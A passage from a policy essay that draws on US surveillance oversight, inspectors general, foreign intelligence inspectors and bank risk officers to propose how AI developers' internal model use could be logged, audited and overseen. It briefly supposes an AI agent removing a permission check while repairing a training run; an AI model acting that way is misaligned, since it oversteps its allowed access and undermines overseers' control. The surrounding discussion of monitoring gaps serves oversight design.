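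The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also reports that Justice Department officials had heard of some staff reading through the material by hand instead of searching it. This is slow and leaves no search to review. Something similar could happen at AI developers if logging made approved tools unpleasant to use and engineers switched to tools that recorded less.

### Searches that never reached the log

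In August 2024 the Justice Department's lawyers learned about a filter in the FBI's main search system. An employee viewing a foreign target's messages could choose from a list of the people in contact with that target and see only their messages. The lawyers eventually concluded that each use of the filter was a search. The system had not treated these uses as searches, so it had not required approval or a written reason and had kept no record.

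The lawyers told the court promptly, but the FBI did not switch the filter off until early 2025. It later restored the filter with proper logging. Because the filter only narrowed an earlier search, the lawyers thought most uses would have passed the three tests if the first search had, but nobody can check this. Just Security correctly concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 and 2025 is unknown, although nothing suggests that the filter hid close to the hundreds of thousands of searches that disappeared from the count.

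The problem may have continued. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, cites press reports that a classified court ruling in 2026 found the FBI using another such filter, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* accuses the government of breaking the law by keeping it secret. Until the government publishes the ruling, outsiders cannot judge how many searches were involved.

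Wrong labels cause a smaller gap. If an employee labels a search for an American as a search for a foreigner, the lawyers see it only if it is in one of their samples. They found 66 such errors in the year after the 2024 law, about 0.6% of the searches sampled. One employee using old guidance made 37 of them.

A log cannot reveal searches that it never recorded. Reviewers of an AI developer should therefore ask for a demonstration of every way to run a model, including filters, shortcuts and test tools, and then check whether the log recorded each one.

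### Searches for politicians and journalists

Since 2022 the FBI's deputy director has had to approve searches for politicians and journalists. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the Justice Department's inspector general that he read each request closely and turned down several. The inspector general's staff could not examine those refusals because the FBI keeps no record of them. They recommended keeping one, perhaps in a simple spreadsheet. The FBI replied that this would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. That answer is weak because reviewers could use a list of refusals to check whether the approver applied the same standard to both political parties.

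The 2024 law bars political appointees from approving these searches. Dan Bongino, who became the FBI's deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career employee there, but the FBI appointed him to a career position and so did not count him as a political appointee. He declined a voluntary interview, and the inspector general's staff did not try to compel one, mainly because he had held the post for only about a month of the period under review. They found no violation of the ban.

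Searches for political, media and religious figures then rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that it had not formally studied the increase, but suggested that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules might explain it. Even if they do, an outside reviewer should read these searches first, because they are the ones a government would be most tempted to misuse. The equivalent at an AI developer would be sessions that the chief executive or a close deputy had personally approved.

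### The law lapses

The 2024 law renewed Section 702 for only two years, and in 2026 Congress failed to agree on what should follow. The House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal on 29 April, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress extended the existing law to 12 June, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reported.

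The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking up the House bill. Democrats then refused to support another extension because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. The House rejected a short extension by 198 to 218, according to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The law lapsed on 12 June.

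The surveillance did not stop when the law expired, because agencies can continue it until the court's existing yearly approval runs out, as Shutt explains in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In November, senators who support renewal disagreed about whether it could still pass in 2026. The House bill would require the intelligence director's office to conduct a monthly review of every FBI search for an American and would make knowing violations of the search rules a crime.

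The 2024 law required the Justice Department to check every search for an American only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. DOJ OIG had recommended that the department's lawyers continue the checks after that date, and the FBI said it would keep working with them to review all such searches. Expiry dates force legislators to look at a programme again, but a law on AI inspection should make the duty to inspect last at least as long as the activity being inspected.

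### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

Most of the FBI's violations were mistakes or misunderstandings. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has published a list of deliberate violations by its own staff. In September 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden's leaks, NSA inspector general George Ellard wrote to Senator Charles Grassley describing 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had intentionally misused the agency's surveillance systems. Many of the cases involved the staff members' partners or former partners.

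| What the employee did | How the case came to light |
|---|---|
| Searched six email addresses of a former girlfriend on the first day of access, in 2005 | An audit of searches found it four days later |
| Searched for the communications of a spouse in the military | A review of audit logs |
| Monitored the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003 | One of the women told another government employee that she suspected it |
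| Monitored a foreign number found in her husband's phone, in 2004 | She reported it herself |
| Searched a foreign girlfriend's phone number, in 2004 | He admitted it in 2011, before a lie detector test |

Log reviews could catch misuse very quickly, as the first case shows. But another employee listened to women's calls for about five years before one of them became suspicious, and a third kept his misuse secret for seven. The list includes only discovered cases, so it can't be used to count those the audits missed. Several of the employees resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them.

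Accidental violations were far more common. In August 2013 the Washington Post published an internal NSA audit that counted 2,776 violations in a year. In an earlier incident, a programming error confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's international code, 20, and the agency intercepted a large number of calls from the US capital. Another report by the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had not finished building a system to prevent improper searches for Americans, according to POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct.

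### A description that did not match the system

In 2013 the government also declassified court orders from 2009 about a different NSA programme. Since 2006 the court had let the agency collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Analysts could search the records only for numbers they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism.

The agency also ran an "alert list", which automatically compared each day's new records with thousands of phone numbers. It had told the court that every number on the list met the standard. In January 2009, only about 11% did (1,935 of 17,835). The error emerged after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the agency and then asked the agency to confirm how the list worked.

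The NSA explained that no single person had fully understood the system's technical design. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March 2009 that staff had broken the privacy rules so often that this part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". For several months he made the agency get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies.

The court had repeatedly renewed the programme based on a false description, and its judges could not test the system themselves. The same thing could easily happen at an AI developer, where different teams build the model, the safety filters and the log. A reviewer can guard against it by running a few planned sessions and checking whether the system handles them as the company described.

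### Inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads an office that both approves surveillance warrants and inspects how agencies use them. Other senior judges review each warrant after a minister has signed it, and inspectors visit the agencies and examine their records. Because one office does both, the inspectors' findings can affect whether an agency gets its next warrant.

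The office learned about one of the worst failures of MI5, the domestic security agency, because MI5 reported it. In February 2019 MI5 told the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, that it had lost proper control of intercepted data in part of its computer system. MI5 could not be sure who had copied the data or whether staff had deleted it when the law required. Fulford called the way MI5 had held the data "undoubtedly unlawful" and said he would need more assurance than usual before approving its warrants. The campaign group Liberty said court documents showed MI5 had known about the problem for about three years.

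In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 until 2019. It also found that the Home Office had not made adequate inquiries before approving warrants. The judges who approved the warrants had relied on MI5's assurances about how it stored data, much as the American court had relied on the NSA's account of its alert list.

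The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, depends less on what the agencies choose to tell it, because the law gives it direct access to the systems of the civilian and military intelligence services. Its investigators can search the records themselves instead of waiting for staff to select them. A separate board approves the most intrusive operations in advance.

The committee can also issue orders. In June 2022 its complaints department upheld a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the two services to delete five large data sets that they had kept too long. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 lets the committee order the services to stop some cyber operations, and the services can appeal to the Netherlands' highest administrative court.

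Direct access would probably have helped in the American and British cases. A reviewer who could open the FBI's search system might have noticed the filter before August 2024, and one who could explore MI5's storage might have found data that should no longer have been there. Direct access still requires reviewers who know where to look, and each outsider's account gives intruders another possible way in.

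### Where the parallel fails

Intelligence searches are fewer and shorter than AI sessions. One person could check the 9,089 searches in the inspector general's review in about a working year, at ten minutes each. OpenAI's internal coding sessions number in the tens of millions.

A search is also a single act with a stated purpose, whereas an AI session can last for hours and move away from its original purpose. An engineer might honestly write that an agent's task is to repair a training run, and the agent might then remove a permission check to do it. Approving the stated reason in advance would not prevent this, so a reviewer would have to compare that reason with everything the agent did.

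There is no accepted test for a proper session either. Justice Department lawyers can ask whether a phone number was likely to produce foreign intelligence, guided by years of court rulings. Someone reviewing a developer would mostly have to rely on the company's own rules, which may be vague or change from month to month.

The method would work best for rare events with a clear beginning, such as switching off a safety filter, copying model weights, giving an agent wider permissions or exempting an account from logging. A developer could require a written reason and a second person's approval for each one, and an outside reviewer could check them all. Ordinary sessions would still need sampling and automated screening.

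The court is harder to replace. The FBI changed its system after the 2018 and 2021 rulings because it needed the judges' approval to continue. A private developer needs no court's permission to run its own model on its own computers. If a reviewer found thousands of improper sessions, no yearly decision would depend on that finding. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend internal use applies only in an emergency.

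A yearly licence for internal use of the most capable models would come closer to the court's role. Independent judges should grant it rather than officials, who could use it to pressure developers. The judges would need their own technical staff, since the American court approved the phone-records programme for almost three years without learning how the alert list worked.

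## Inspectors general and the conditions of their effectiveness

The Justice Department's inspector general, one of more than 70 in the US government, provided the fullest account of the FBI's searches. Since 1978, these officials have exposed abuses that courts and legislators missed, but presidents have dismissed several inspectors general soon after they reported unwelcome findings. Both the exposures and the dismissals are relevant to creating a similar post inside an AI developer.

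### What the law gives them

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal and a run of fraud cases in federal agencies. The law, reproduced in the housing department inspector general's *Inspector General Act of 1978, as Amended*, requires inspectors general to keep both their agency's head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems.

Before 1989, the CIA's inspector general answered only to the director. The CIA's *Briefing Book for the DDCI*, an internal document from before the law changed, records that the inspector general had known of questionable activities, some of which continued for years with the approval of top management. It also records the view of Lawrence Houston, formerly the agency's top lawyer, that the inspector general's work would lose its candour if it went directly to anyone but the director. Congress rejected that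 view in 1989, after the CIA's internal inquiry into the Iran-Contra affair had proved inadequate, and created an inspector general's post that the president fills with the Senate's approval.

| | Most large agencies (1978 Act, as amended) | CIA (1989 law, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the president and Senate, for ability and regardless of party | The same, with experience in foreign intelligence |
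| Records | All the agency's records | All records relevant to the inspector general's duties |
| Subpoenas | For documents held outside the government | The same |
| Money and lawyers | Separate budget request; own legal counsel | The same |
| Reports | To the agency's head and Congress every six months; urgent problems within days | To the director and the intelligence committees, on a similar timetable |
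| Power to halt an inquiry | None for most agency heads | The director may halt one, but must explain why to the committees |
| Removal | By the president, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons | The same |

The provisions in the last two rows limit the inspector general's independence most. The *IG Act of 1978*, as published by the inspectors general's council (CIGIE), bars an agency's head from preventing an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service lists six exceptions: the heads of the Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury departments, the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve Board. They can halt an inquiry only for stated reasons, such as national security, and must explain the decision to Congress within 30 days. The CIA statute, as published by govinfo, lets the director stop an audit or investigation even after the inspector general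 has decided to complete it.

An AI developer's chief executive would probably ask for a similar power, arguing that some research is too sensitive for an investigator to see. The duty to explain makes such a power tolerable, because outsiders then learn that an inquiry was halted and that there is something to look into. In 1998, for example, Attorney General Janet Reno held back a finished report on alleged links between the CIA and cocaine dealers, but released it about six months later.

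Most inspectors general also cannot compel former employees to testify. An official who expects awkward questions can avoid them by resigning, and an executive at an AI developer could do the same unless the law or an employment contract required them to answer questions after leaving.

### The CIA's detention review

In January 2003 the CIA's head of operations told its inspector general, John Helgerson, that officers had used unauthorised methods on a prisoner. Helgerson's staff were also investigating a death in custody. They interviewed more than 100 people and read more than 38,000 pages of documents for a review they finished in May 2004.

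They found that interrogators had gone beyond what Justice Department lawyers had approved. One officer had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Interrogators had used waterboarding, which simulates drowning, 183 times on another prisoner. They concluded that the programme had produced useful intelligence, but found no evidence that the plots prisoners described had been imminent.

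The CIA's director suspended the harshest methods the next month. The agency soon resumed some of them with new approval from the Justice Department, and the programme did not formally end until 2009. Helgerson could not make the agency stop, even though he had excellent access and had established much of what happened a decade before the Senate published its detention study.

In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry, led by one of his aides, into Helgerson's office after officers complained that its investigations were slow and biased. Members of Congress objected that the inquiry could intimidate the inspector general. In February 2008 Hayden told staff that Helgerson had agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman to hear complaints about the office and an official to check the quality of its work.

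These were reasonable changes, since a long investigation can ruin the career of someone who did nothing wrong. But Hayden should not have chosen the person who investigated the investigators. A committee of inspectors general now hears complaints against inspectors general. From October 2020 to March 2025 it received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations, according to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). GAO recommended stronger oversight and more consistent investigations. A committee drawn from several AI developers might do the same job, though competitors would need strict limits on what they could read about each other.

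### Errors in surveillance applications

To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the FBI applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Nobody represents the target, so the judge depends on the FBI to describe the evidence accurately. Under rules known as the Woods Procedures, agents must keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in the application.

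In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff examined over a million documents, conducted more than 170 interviews, and found 17 significant errors or omissions. For example, the FBI had not told the court that another agency had approved Page as a contact for part of the period in question. An FBI lawyer had altered an email about this and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. But Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, which disappointed many who had demanded the review.

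Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. His auditors chose 29 applications concerning other Americans and asked for the supporting files.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| First look, March 2020 | 4 of the 29 files missing; problems in all the other 25, averaging about 20 each |
| The department's own review, 2020 | 209 errors in the 29 applications, 4 of which it considered material |
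| Final audit, September 2021 | More than 400 breaches of the file rules in the 29 applications |
| Wider search, September 2021 | Files missing or incomplete for 183 of more than 7,000 applications |

The counts of 400 breaches and four material errors are both accurate, so a critic could quote the first and a defender the second. Many of the breaches were missing paperwork for statements that turned out to be true, but the department under review decided which errors were material. A law on AI inspection should give that judgment to someone other than the organization under review, or at least let the inspector general publish a different count.

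The two reviews also found different kinds of problems. An auditor who checks each statement against a file will find unsupported claims but will not notice facts the agents left out. The most damaging problems in the Page applications were omissions, which Horowitz's staff found by reading the wider investigation. Someone reviewing an AI developer's safety report would also need to read records the report does not cite.

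### A complaint the director withheld

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general who covers all the US intelligence agencies. It alleged that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. The law gave Atkinson 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible and concerned an urgent matter. He decided that it met both conditions and passed it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, on 26 August.

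Under the law, the director "shall" send such a complaint to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. Maguire instead consulted the White House and the Justice Department, whose lawyers concluded that the complaint was not legally an "urgent concern" because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. Maguire later said he had acted lawfully in an unprecedented situation.

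Atkinson told the committees on 9 September that the complaint existed, but not what was in it. That was enough for the House Intelligence Committee to issue a subpoena and for the press to take up the story, and Congress received the complaint on 25 September. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

The procedure sent the complaint through someone who worked for the person it was about, and it would have failed if Atkinson had not had the right to contact Congress. A developer could easily repeat the mistake by having its safety officer's reports to a regulator go through the company's lawyers or chief executive first.

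### The dismissals of 2020 and 2025

Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020 and told reporters the next day that Atkinson had done a terrible job with the complaint. In May, at the request of Secretary of State Mike Pompeo, he removed the State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, whose office was investigating Pompeo. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* counts two permanent and two acting inspectors general removed or replaced within two months. *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, counts five in early 2020.

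Trump gave Congress the notice that the law then required. His only stated reason was that he no longer had confidence in the official, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*. At least one court had accepted that explanation in an earlier case.

Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" for removing an inspector general (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). It also restricted the president's ability to put an inspector general on leave during the 30-day notice period, since doing so would make the notice meaningless. The law still did not limit the president's grounds for removal.

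On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities", after which the agencies cut off the officials' devices and access to buildings. Congress received no advance notice. According to Lawfare, the White House also sent a career Treasury official a notice of dismissal from an inspector general post the official did not hold, and did not reply when the office asked what it meant. The mistake suggests that no one had considered each case individually.

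In February, Trump dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development the day after his office published a report on how cuts had weakened oversight of foreign aid. *Undoing Accountability* (2026), published by Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the dismissals, argues that several removals closely followed critical reports or disclosures to Congress, and that most replacements had close ties to the administration or other problems. The timing suggests a link to the reports or disclosures in individual cases, but it cannot explain the January dismissals, which removed officials with very different records on the same evening.

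### A violation without a remedy

Eight of the dismissed officials sued, stating in their complaint, *Storch v. Hegseth*, that together they had overseen more than $5 trillion in yearly spending and about 80% of the federal workforce. The Justice Department replied that the president could remove them at any time because the law puts the duty to notify Congress in a separate sentence from the power to remove, according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, an AP story reposted by AM 920 The Answer. Eric Soskin (2025), a former inspector general, supported the government in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin*, arguing that removal at will is the Constitution's "overwhelming default rule".

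On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had broken the Inspector General Act, Law & Crime reported, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors general he had removed. A court orders reinstatement only to prevent irreparable harm, and she thought losing 30 days in office did not qualify. If she reinstated them, Trump could give proper notice and remove them a month later.

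The plaintiffs also argued that the dismissals weakened oversight. Reyes answered that any such harm would fall on the institution, not on the plaintiffs (quoted in the blog View from Three Capitals, 2025). The blog objects that the public interest should have counted for more, because people who know of fraud may not report it to an acting official they consider loyal to the president. That is a fair criticism of the result, but the problem lies mostly in the statute, which protects the public by giving rights to an official whose personal loss is small.

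Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided a larger dispute about removals. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for a ruling on the remaining claims, which include back pay.

### Removal power after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court decided that dispute on 29 June 2026, holding six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's reasons for dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission. The majority reasoned that officials who exercise the president's executive power must be removable at will, because otherwise voters could not hold the president responsible for what those officials do. The decision overruled a precedent from 1935.

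This makes stronger protection for presidentially appointed inspectors general much less likely to survive in court. After the 2020 dismissals, members of Congress proposed allowing removal only for specific kinds of misconduct. A court could conceivably treat the post differently because inspectors general don't write regulations or prosecute anyone, but relying on that would be unwise.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors the same day, on historical grounds, and left open the status of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. Many smaller agencies appoint their own inspectors general, who may fall into this group.

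Lower courts have since ruled against the administration in several cases about less senior officials. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman held that dismissals based only on the president's constitutional authority broke civil service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, 2026). In December another judge allowed a dismissed immigration judge's challenge to proceed (Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). A law professor quoted in CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* said a related case before a full federal appeals court is likely to reach the Supreme Court.

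The most useful ruling for designing a new post concerns the Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster. A 2021 reform requires an advisory board's approval to remove the broadcaster's director. Trump dismissed six of the board's seven members, and officials then tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, without the board's approval. In November 2026 an appeals court unanimously upheld an order blocking the removal, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026). The judges reasoned that the president kept enough control because he could replace the board.

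Abramowitz had a better remedy than the inspectors general because the law required a board's agreement to the removal as well as a letter. But a president willing to wait could appoint a friendly board, with the Senate's approval, and then remove the director lawfully. Likewise, a rule that a developer's board must approve a safety officer's removal would be weak if the chief executive could choose the board.

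These constitutional limits should not prevent Congress from protecting an employee of a private developer, because the president's removal power covers executive branch officials. They matter more for a government inspector general stationed inside the company. A president who wanted to misuse the developer's AI could dismiss that official at will.

### What protection is worth when a president ignores it

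Rules requiring notice of an inspector general's removal work only if someone will respond to the notice. Ronald Reagan dismissed all sitting inspectors general in 1981 but rehired several because of objections in Congress, without a court order. The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025 did not return. Days after those dismissals, Lawfare (2025) argued that the officials' independence depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress would defend them, and doubted that it would.

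The law still enabled a court to find the dismissals illegal. Later legislators and voters can use that finding, and the dismissed officials may yet receive back pay. These results offer little reassurance to an official deciding whether to publish a damaging report next week.

A statute for AI developers could rely on automatic consequences that don't depend on a judge or a committee chairman willing to act. For example, if a company removed its inspector general without the required approval, a copy of that person's open files could go immediately to the outside reviewer, and the company's permission to use its most capable models internally could lapse until a successor took office. The company would gain little by dismissing someone to stop an investigation. A government that wanted the investigation to end could still decline to enforce the rule, which is a reason to send the files to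 more than one recipient.

A government can weaken inspectors general by withholding money as well as by dismissing them. According to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, the White House budget office decided in September 2025 not to release funds to the inspectors general's council, which trains their staff and hosts dozens of their websites and complaint hotlines. A law that guarantees a separate budget also needs to require that the money be released.

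### Counting savings

Garcia (2025), a House Democrat, defended the inspectors general by noting that they returned $18 for every taxpayer dollar in the 2024 financial year. Supporters often use such figures because they are simple and appeal to both parties. But the returns include money that auditors believe an agency could recover or spend better, as well as money it has recovered. An office that costs $10 million can report an 18-to-1 return by questioning a single $180 million contract, even if the agency gets back only part of it.

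The ratio also leaves out some of the most important work. Helgerson's detention review and Horowitz's audit of surveillance applications saved almost no money. Abuses that an inspector general deters are not counted either, because they never happen. An office that used the ratio to set its priorities would move investigators off work on secret prisons and onto overpriced contracts.

Paul Light made a broader version of this argument in *Monitoring Government* (1993), a study of the system's first 15 years. He found that inspectors general concentrated on checking whether people follow rules, rather than on judging whether programmes work or helping agencies build the staff and systems to run them well. They did so, he argued, because checking compliance quickly produces findings, savings and prosecutions that legislators can celebrate. He saw little evidence that government had become more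 trustworthy or effective as a result.

An AI developer could fall into the same habit by counting the sessions it reviewed or the employees it disciplined. Better measures would include how many staged misuses its monitors caught, how quickly managers fixed a known weakness, and whether outsiders later found a serious problem that the inspector general had missed.

### Finding violations and changing behaviour

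In *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), the legal scholar Shirin Sinnar compared investigations by inspectors general of national security programmes after the September 2001 attacks. The best of them made secret practices public, found violations that no court had considered, and questioned conduct where the law was unclear. They were much less successful at getting senior officials punished or victims compensated, and agencies tended to accept new procedures more readily than they accepted blame.

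One of the strongest cases concerned national security letters, which let the FBI demand phone and financial records without a judge's approval. From 2003 to 2005, FBI staff reported 26 possible violations to the bureau's lawyers. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined just 77 investigative files and found 22 more that nobody had reported. Congress had ordered the review, so the inspector general did not have to wait for a complaint or negotiate its scope. Any AI law that relies on developers to report their own incidents could miss some in the same way.

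Margo Schlanger's *Offices of Goodness* (2014) examines a less adversarial kind of internal office, drawing on her experience running the civil rights office at the Department of Homeland Security. Such an office promotes a value other than the agency's main goal, such as privacy, and cannot order anyone to do anything. It gains influence by joining decisions early, answering complaints and finding allies outside the agency. Colleagues stop inviting its staff to meetings if they oppose everything, but staff who try too hard to be welcome start to think like the rest of the agency.

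The arrangement is also fragile. In March 2025 the department cut almost all the staff of Schlanger's former office. A developer needs both an adviser of this kind and an investigator, because the adviser can prevent harm that the investigator would only discover later. One person would struggle to do both jobs, because engineers are less likely to ask for early advice from someone who might open a case against them.

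### Acting officials and empty posts

When an agency leaves the job unfilled, a deputy or another official usually runs the office as acting inspector general. The CIA had no confirmed inspector general from January 2015 to June 2021. Vacancies have been widespread since the 2025 dismissals. CREW, a watchdog group, reported that over 55% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts had no confirmed holder. Miller, a Senate witness, put the share at more than 75% as of October, a different date from CREW's count.

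POGO argued in a statement carried by Common Dreams (2012) that acting officials are generally less effective because temporary leaders struggle to set long-term priorities. But GAO found in 2018 that vacancies had not affected offices' ability to carry out their duties, according to Good Morning America. GAO relied largely on surveys of people in those offices, who might not notice or admit that they had become more cautious.

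Individual acting inspectors general have differed in their independence. Charles Edwards, the acting inspector general at Homeland Security from 2011 to 2013, wanted the permanent job. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2014 that he had compromised the office's independence and had delayed or changed reports at senior officials' request. By contrast, the Pentagon inspector general's office, also under an acting head, found in December 2025 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had put sensitive information at risk by using the messaging app Signal to discuss a planned strike. Hegseth had declined an interview and had begun an overhaul of the office that House Oversight Democrats (2025) challenged in a November letter.

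CBPP argues that inspectors general have been unusually quiet since the dismissals, and cites a whistleblower's allegation that the acting inspector general at the Social Security Administration had an informal policy of not criticising the administration's cost-cutting team. Large investigations can take more than a year, so ordinary delay may explain some of the silence. The evidence suggests that nobody should hold the post while hoping that the people under investigation will make the appointment permanent, though it does not show that acting officials always fail.

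### Australia's inspector outside the agencies

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, created by a 1986 law, has a similar title but works outside the agencies it oversees. The office has its own staff and budget and covers several intelligence agencies, so no agency head supervises it. It can enter their premises, demand documents and require people to answer questions under oath.

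The Australian inspector general's staff inspect the agencies' records regularly, without waiting for a complaint. American inspectors general can do this too, but they choose most of their subjects one at a time. The Australian arrangement would suit an internal use log, which grows every day.

The prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before recommending an appointment. The inspector-general serves a fixed term of up to five years, and the government can remove them early only on limited grounds, such as misbehaviour or incapacity. The prime minister can cut sensitive passages from the annual report before Parliament sees it, but the opposition leader receives the full version in confidence and can therefore tell whether the cuts were made for security reasons or to protect the government.

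The office can recommend action but cannot order it. In 2012 it reported on Mamdouh Habib, an Australian whom the United States had sent to Egypt and then held at Guantánamo Bay. It found that Australian agencies had not taken part in the transfer, but it criticised their record-keeping and recommended an apology to Habib's wife for failing to keep her properly informed.

An outsider is less likely to hear about problems in casual conversation. The Australian office has also been small for its task, and an official review in 2017 recommended expanding it to about 50 people. Its calmer history may be due to politics as well as law, because no Australian prime minister has tested its protections as severely as Trump tested the American ones.

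### Conditions for an effective inspector general

1. Access to every record. From 2010 the FBI withheld some wiretap, grand jury and credit records from the Justice Department's inspector general until other officials approved their release. The department's lawyers largely supported the FBI in 2015, and Congress had to pass another law in December 2016 to settle the matter. An AI statute should name the internal use log, the raw transcripts and the list of all models that staff can run, and should override any contract or company policy that restricts them.

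2. Protected tenure. Atkinson had a right to have Congress notified and lost the job anyway, while Abramowitz kept his because removal required a board's approval. An inspector general at a developer should have a fixed term that only a body outside the chief executive's control can end early.

3. An outside recipient. The Ukraine complaint reached Congress because Atkinson could reveal that it existed. An inspector general should be able to send the whole complaint directly to a regulator and to legislators from more than one party, at the same moment as it goes to the company.

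4. Technical staff. A former US military inspector general told The War Horse of receiving only three business days of training before starting the job. Reading a developer's log takes people who can write searches, run the models and recognise when a monitor is not recording, and the office must be able to pay them enough to stay.

5. A duty to respond. Eight days after Horowitz's report on the Page applications, the surveillance court ordered the FBI to explain by 10 January 2020 how it would prevent similar errors, and the FBI filed a plan on time. A recommendation to a developer needs a deadline too, with a regulator or court that can reject an inadequate answer.

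6. Publication. The CIA's detention review was finished in May 2004, but the public could read a substantial part of it only in August 2009, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The law should set a date by which a developer must propose its redactions, let someone else decide disputes over them, and require the report to appear even if the company is still objecting.

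## Risk, compliance and data protection officers in companies

A safety officer at an AI developer, unlike a government's inspector general, works for a company with products to sell. Banks, European businesses and the aircraft maker Boeing employ people whose job includes objecting to their employer's plans. Their experience suggests that these officers can restrain a company to some degree, especially if they have senior standing, access to the board and a regulator who acts on what they report. There is much less evidence that they can restrain a determined chief executive.

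### Strong risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer measures risk across all its businesses and objects when it grows too large. Traders and executives have a reason to resist these objections, because they can earn large bonuses from bets that usually pay off but occasionally ruin the bank.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management every year. The score depended on whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive and one of the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent members had worked in finance.

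The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7%. Between 1995 and 2010, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) went with tail risk 5% to 13% lower the following year, depending on the statistical model. For an average bank, that means losing about 4.1% to 4.4% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%, a modest improvement.

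Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. There is only weak evidence that these banks did better because their risk officers kept them out of risky mortgage securities. Banks with higher scores appeared to hold fewer of these securities, but the link disappeared when Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted more carefully for bank size.

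### Risk officers who report to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined whom banks' risk officers reported to. Their sample had 372 US banks, but they had data on reporting lines for only 85, mostly large ones. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven of these 85 banks and to the chief executive at six.

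From July 2007 to December 2008, the 85 banks' shares lost 26% on average. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the 72 banks where no risk officer reported to the board or the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse than those 72.

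This result depends on 13 banks, so one or two unusual cases could have changed it considerably. The 52-point gap between the two groups also seems too large for a reporting line alone to explain. One of the three authors worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so they had a professional interest in showing that risk officers matter.

The study is more persuasive as a warning against relying on titles. Share prices fell just as much at banks with a risk officer on the executive board as at other banks. Banks with a separate risk committee did worse unless the committee met often. By the study's estimates, a committee had to meet about seven times a year to make up the difference, while the typical committee met four times.

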